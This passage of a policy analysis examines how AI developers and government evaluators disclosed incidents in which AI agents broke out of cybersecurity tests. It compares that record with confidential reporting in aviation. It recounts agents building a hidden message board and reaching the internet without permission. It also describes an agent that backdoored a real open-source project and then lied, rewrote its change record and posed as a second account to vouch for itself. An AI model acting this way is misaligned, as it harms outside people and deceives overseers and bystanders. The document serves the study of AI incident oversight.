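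Anthropic did not notice its breaches until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Six of those runs, which made up the three incidents, had reached the systems of real organisations. Neither Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, nor the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed. Secrecy rules cannot explain the months of delay in reporting, because none of them knew there was anything to report.

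Google knew about the breaches from late July but made nothing public until the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, so the known delay is in telling the public, and the authorities may have heard much sooner.

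Irregular also ran Google's test and told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic published on 30 July and Meta on 6 August. Google has not cited any legal restriction that the other two did not face, so its silence looks like a company decision.

### The Medicare breach

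The Medicare case has the best paper trail, because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but it did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. (Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because of the time difference.)

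Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had hoped to find out what had happened before contacting the organisations affected. He now thought it better to tell people early with partial information. California's law allows 15 days for the incidents it covers, and OpenAI took about twice that.

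The Australian government also caused delays. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not find the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach for nine days. According to the documents, government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on 24 September, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

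OpenAI reported its next breach much faster, telling the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and Kwon credited new alarms that monitor models in real time, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company had also just faced weeks of public criticism. The alarms or the criticism could explain the faster report, and neither involves a change in secrecy law.

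No participant in these five incidents has publicly blamed a secrecy law for a delay. But four of the five came from companies' own tests, where the criminal laws on government secrets had little or no role, so the table is not enough to determine how those laws affect government testers. Long delays do happen without them. METR, a private evaluator, likewise waited until 31 August to publish two of its own security near-misses from March and May (METR, 2026).

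Protect Democracy comes closest to blaming secrecy, in its complaint in the American lawsuit over the AI testing framework. It contrasted the government's silence with the public reports on the Hugging Face attack, and argued that federal secrecy "inhibits this critical safety work" because evaluators cannot tell whether the government already tests for such failures. This is a litigant's argument about hidden rules, and the complaint identifies no incident that went unreported.

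Companies can also leave things out of their reports. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the Hugging Face breach, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report describes a different kind of reporting failure, in which staff noticed the problem but the company did not fully act on it. On about 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board inside Artifactory, a service meant to supply them with software packages.

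On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert on 5 July led responders to evidence that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, told its maker about the flaw the next day and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July.

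According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear. The staff lacked a clear rule about which behaviour to escalate and who could stop a test. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

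Protection from retaliation helps an employee who wants to raise an alarm, but it would not have fixed this, because somebody else has to recognise the alarm and have the authority to act on it.

### AISI's report on its own test

AISI is the only government evaluator in the table, and its staff are subject to the Official Secrets Act. It still published an account of its own mistakes a week after discovering them.

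In July AISI set seven models to attack two simulated computer networks, one established and one new, to compare the networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the models had internet access to download tools, and that AISI had turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions, so the totals are a poor guide to which model is riskier.

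That agent had wrongly concluded that it could reach its target by planting malicious code in a real open-source project. It spent 34 hours trying, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It hid malware in a working bug fix and submitted the fix to the project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and used a second account to vouch for itself.

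The bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the two accounts made him doubt his judgment and that he did not realise an AI agent was running them. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed he had been right. The project's developer rejected the code.

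AISI discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users involved. AISI released a summary and a technical report on Tuesday 4 August, a date that MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) confirms. AISI did not name Demir or the project in either document.

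The account is frank about AISI's part in the incident:

- Some instructions contained an error that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, meaning attempts to trick people.
- AISI had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved.
- It had no monitoring designed to watch a test as it ran.

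AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It could not establish to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, and it planned an independent review by METR.

The Official Secrets Act did not prevent publication because AISI could authorise it, so no employee had to work out whether a disclosure was a crime. Staying silent would also have been difficult. Part of the attack was visible on a public website, outsiders needed a warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents in the previous two weeks. A failure inside a classified network might leave no evidence for outsiders to find.

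AISI's conduct is good evidence that a government evaluator can report its own failure within a week when its managers want to, but it doesn't show what an employee would do if the managers wanted to keep the failure secret. If CAISI had a similar incident after the White House halted its reports, the public might never learn of it.

### Surveys of federal employees and AI workers

Some of the best American evidence on fear of retaliation comes from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which surveyed about 42,000 federal employees in 2010 and published the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011). About 11% said they had recently seen illegal or wasteful activity. Of those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified, about a third said they had experienced reprisals or threats.

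The Board also asked employees what would matter to them in deciding whether to report a problem. They cared most about whether the problem endangered lives. They also cared more about whether the agency would act on the report than about the risk of unpleasant consequences for themselves. If AI evaluators think the same way, an agency that ignores warnings may discourage more reports than one that threatens leakers.

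However, the survey is old and relied on employees' own descriptions of retaliation, which an employer might dispute. It also covered wrongdoing in the general federal workforce, whereas a containment failure may involve no wrongdoing, and a tester with a security clearance has more to lose than most civil servants.

A larger survey by the Office of Personnel Management asked federal employees whether they could disclose a suspected violation of a law, rule or regulation "without fear of reprisal". Around 60% agreed in the mid-2010s. The rest included people with no clear opinion, so the result doesn't show that 40% feared reprisal. The office cancelled the 2025 survey, which would have been the obvious way to measure whether that year's dismissals, including those of inspectors general, had made employees more fearful.

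The evidence on AI workers is thinner, and no representative survey of staff at frontier developers or government test institutes appears to exist. Some signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter stayed anonymous, which suggests that they feared consequences. But all the signatories chose to speak out, so they don't represent employees who were too frightened to sign or who saw no problem.

### Self-censorship after leak prosecutions

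Research on leak prosecutions relies mostly on interviews with journalists. For *With Liberty to Monitor All* (2014), Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union interviewed 46 journalists, along with lawyers and a few officials. The journalists said sources had become less willing to talk, even about unclassified subjects, and linked this to leak prosecutions and the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. Leonard Downie heard similar complaints from the 30 Washington journalists he interviewed for a 2013 report by the Committee to Protect Journalists.

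These accounts are plausible and resemble Hannah Natanson's account of her sources going silent, but they are limited as evidence of deterrence. Journalists have an interest in the outcome and can describe only indirectly why a source stopped calling. Neither report includes counts of conversations before and after a prosecution, so the effect of prosecutions cannot be separated from that of surveillance.

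An official who is afraid to call a newspaper may still report an incident to an inspector general, and might even become more likely to do so. A drop in leaks to the press could therefore accompany a rise, a fall or no change in incident reports through authorised channels.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation regulators have used secrecy to get more reports. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks earlier, but their warning had not reached the rest of the industry.

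The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a reporting programme that offered limited immunity. It soon decided that people would trust the programme more if NASA received the reports, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

A pilot or air traffic controller who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Crimes and accidents do not qualify. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then adds many of the reports to a public database.

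Reports to the system have increased about 20-fold, from about 400 a month in its early years to roughly 100,000 a year recently. This growth does not prove that confidentiality worked, because air traffic also increased and filing a report became easier. There is no comparable count from before 1976. People also file reports to obtain the immunity, so the total partly reflects how much they want protection.

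Denmark provides a clearer before-and-after comparison. Until August 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the report under the country's public-access law. A new law then made reports confidential and gave immunity to those who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as gross negligence. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the state company that runs Danish air traffic control, wrote that it received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

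A 65-fold rise is too large and too sudden for extra flights to explain. But the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed punishment for failing to report, so the new duty may account for some of the rise. Many of the new reports may have described minor events that nobody had expected controllers to report before. Confidentiality and immunity took effect on the same day, so it is impossible to tell from the count which mattered more.

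### Hiding the name or hiding the facts

In aviation, secrecy protects the people who report incidents. NASA publishes the facts they report but withholds their names, and Denmark went further by making it an offence to breach a report's confidentiality. The laws on classified information instead keep the facts themselves secret, and an official who reveals them without permission may face prosecution.

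The law can protect people who report incidents from punishment without keeping their reports confidential, or the reverse. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would let an AI company's employees report in confidence but would not protect their jobs. A federal employee who lawfully gives an unclassified report to a newspaper is protected, but the disclosure isn't confidential because it is meant for publication. The aviation evidence supports a system that offers both and is run by someone other than the agency that can punish the reporter.

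Under such a system, an independent body would accept both parts of the example report from the official, conceal who sent them, pass Part B to the engineers and publish something like Part A. Concealing the sender would be harder than in aviation, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes but perhaps six people worked on the test.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, want investigations to rely less on voluntary cooperation. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony after a serious AI incident, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The proposal would still protect certain confidential information by law, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Arnold and Llerena noted that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the Hugging Face incident only with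 OpenAI's consent.

### Measuring reports that nobody made

The table includes only incidents that eventually became public. It would omit any incident that fear kept secret for good, so even if every delay in the table were short, that could not rule out strong deterrence. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and the public knows the details of only a few.

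Report counts alone cannot show whether secrecy deters reporting. If reports from a secret programme fall, its tests may have become safer, its monitoring may have become worse, or its staff may have become more afraid to report. Researchers also need to know how many incidents happened, including unreported ones.

Anthropic's review suggests a way to test whether secrecy deters reporting. An agency could search its old test records for incidents and check what share of them staff reported at the time. If it did this for classified and unclassified tests that used the same staff and monitoring, a lower reporting rate in the classified tests would be evidence of deterrence. CAISI's joint tests with the NSA might include both kinds.

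The two groups would still differ, because officials tend to classify the more sensitive work. Serious incidents may also be too rare for a reliable comparison, and most researchers wouldn't have access to the records of the classified tests. An inspector general with the right clearance could do the count and publish only the two percentages.

An experiment could separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of punishment more cleanly. Researchers could randomly give each evaluator one of four versions of the example report. The report would be either classified or unclassified, and the law would either protect someone who took it to an inspector general or not. Each evaluator would say whether they would report the incident. People do not always do what they say they would, particularly when their career is at stake, but the answers would show whether the classification mark discourages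 them from reporting even when the law protects them.
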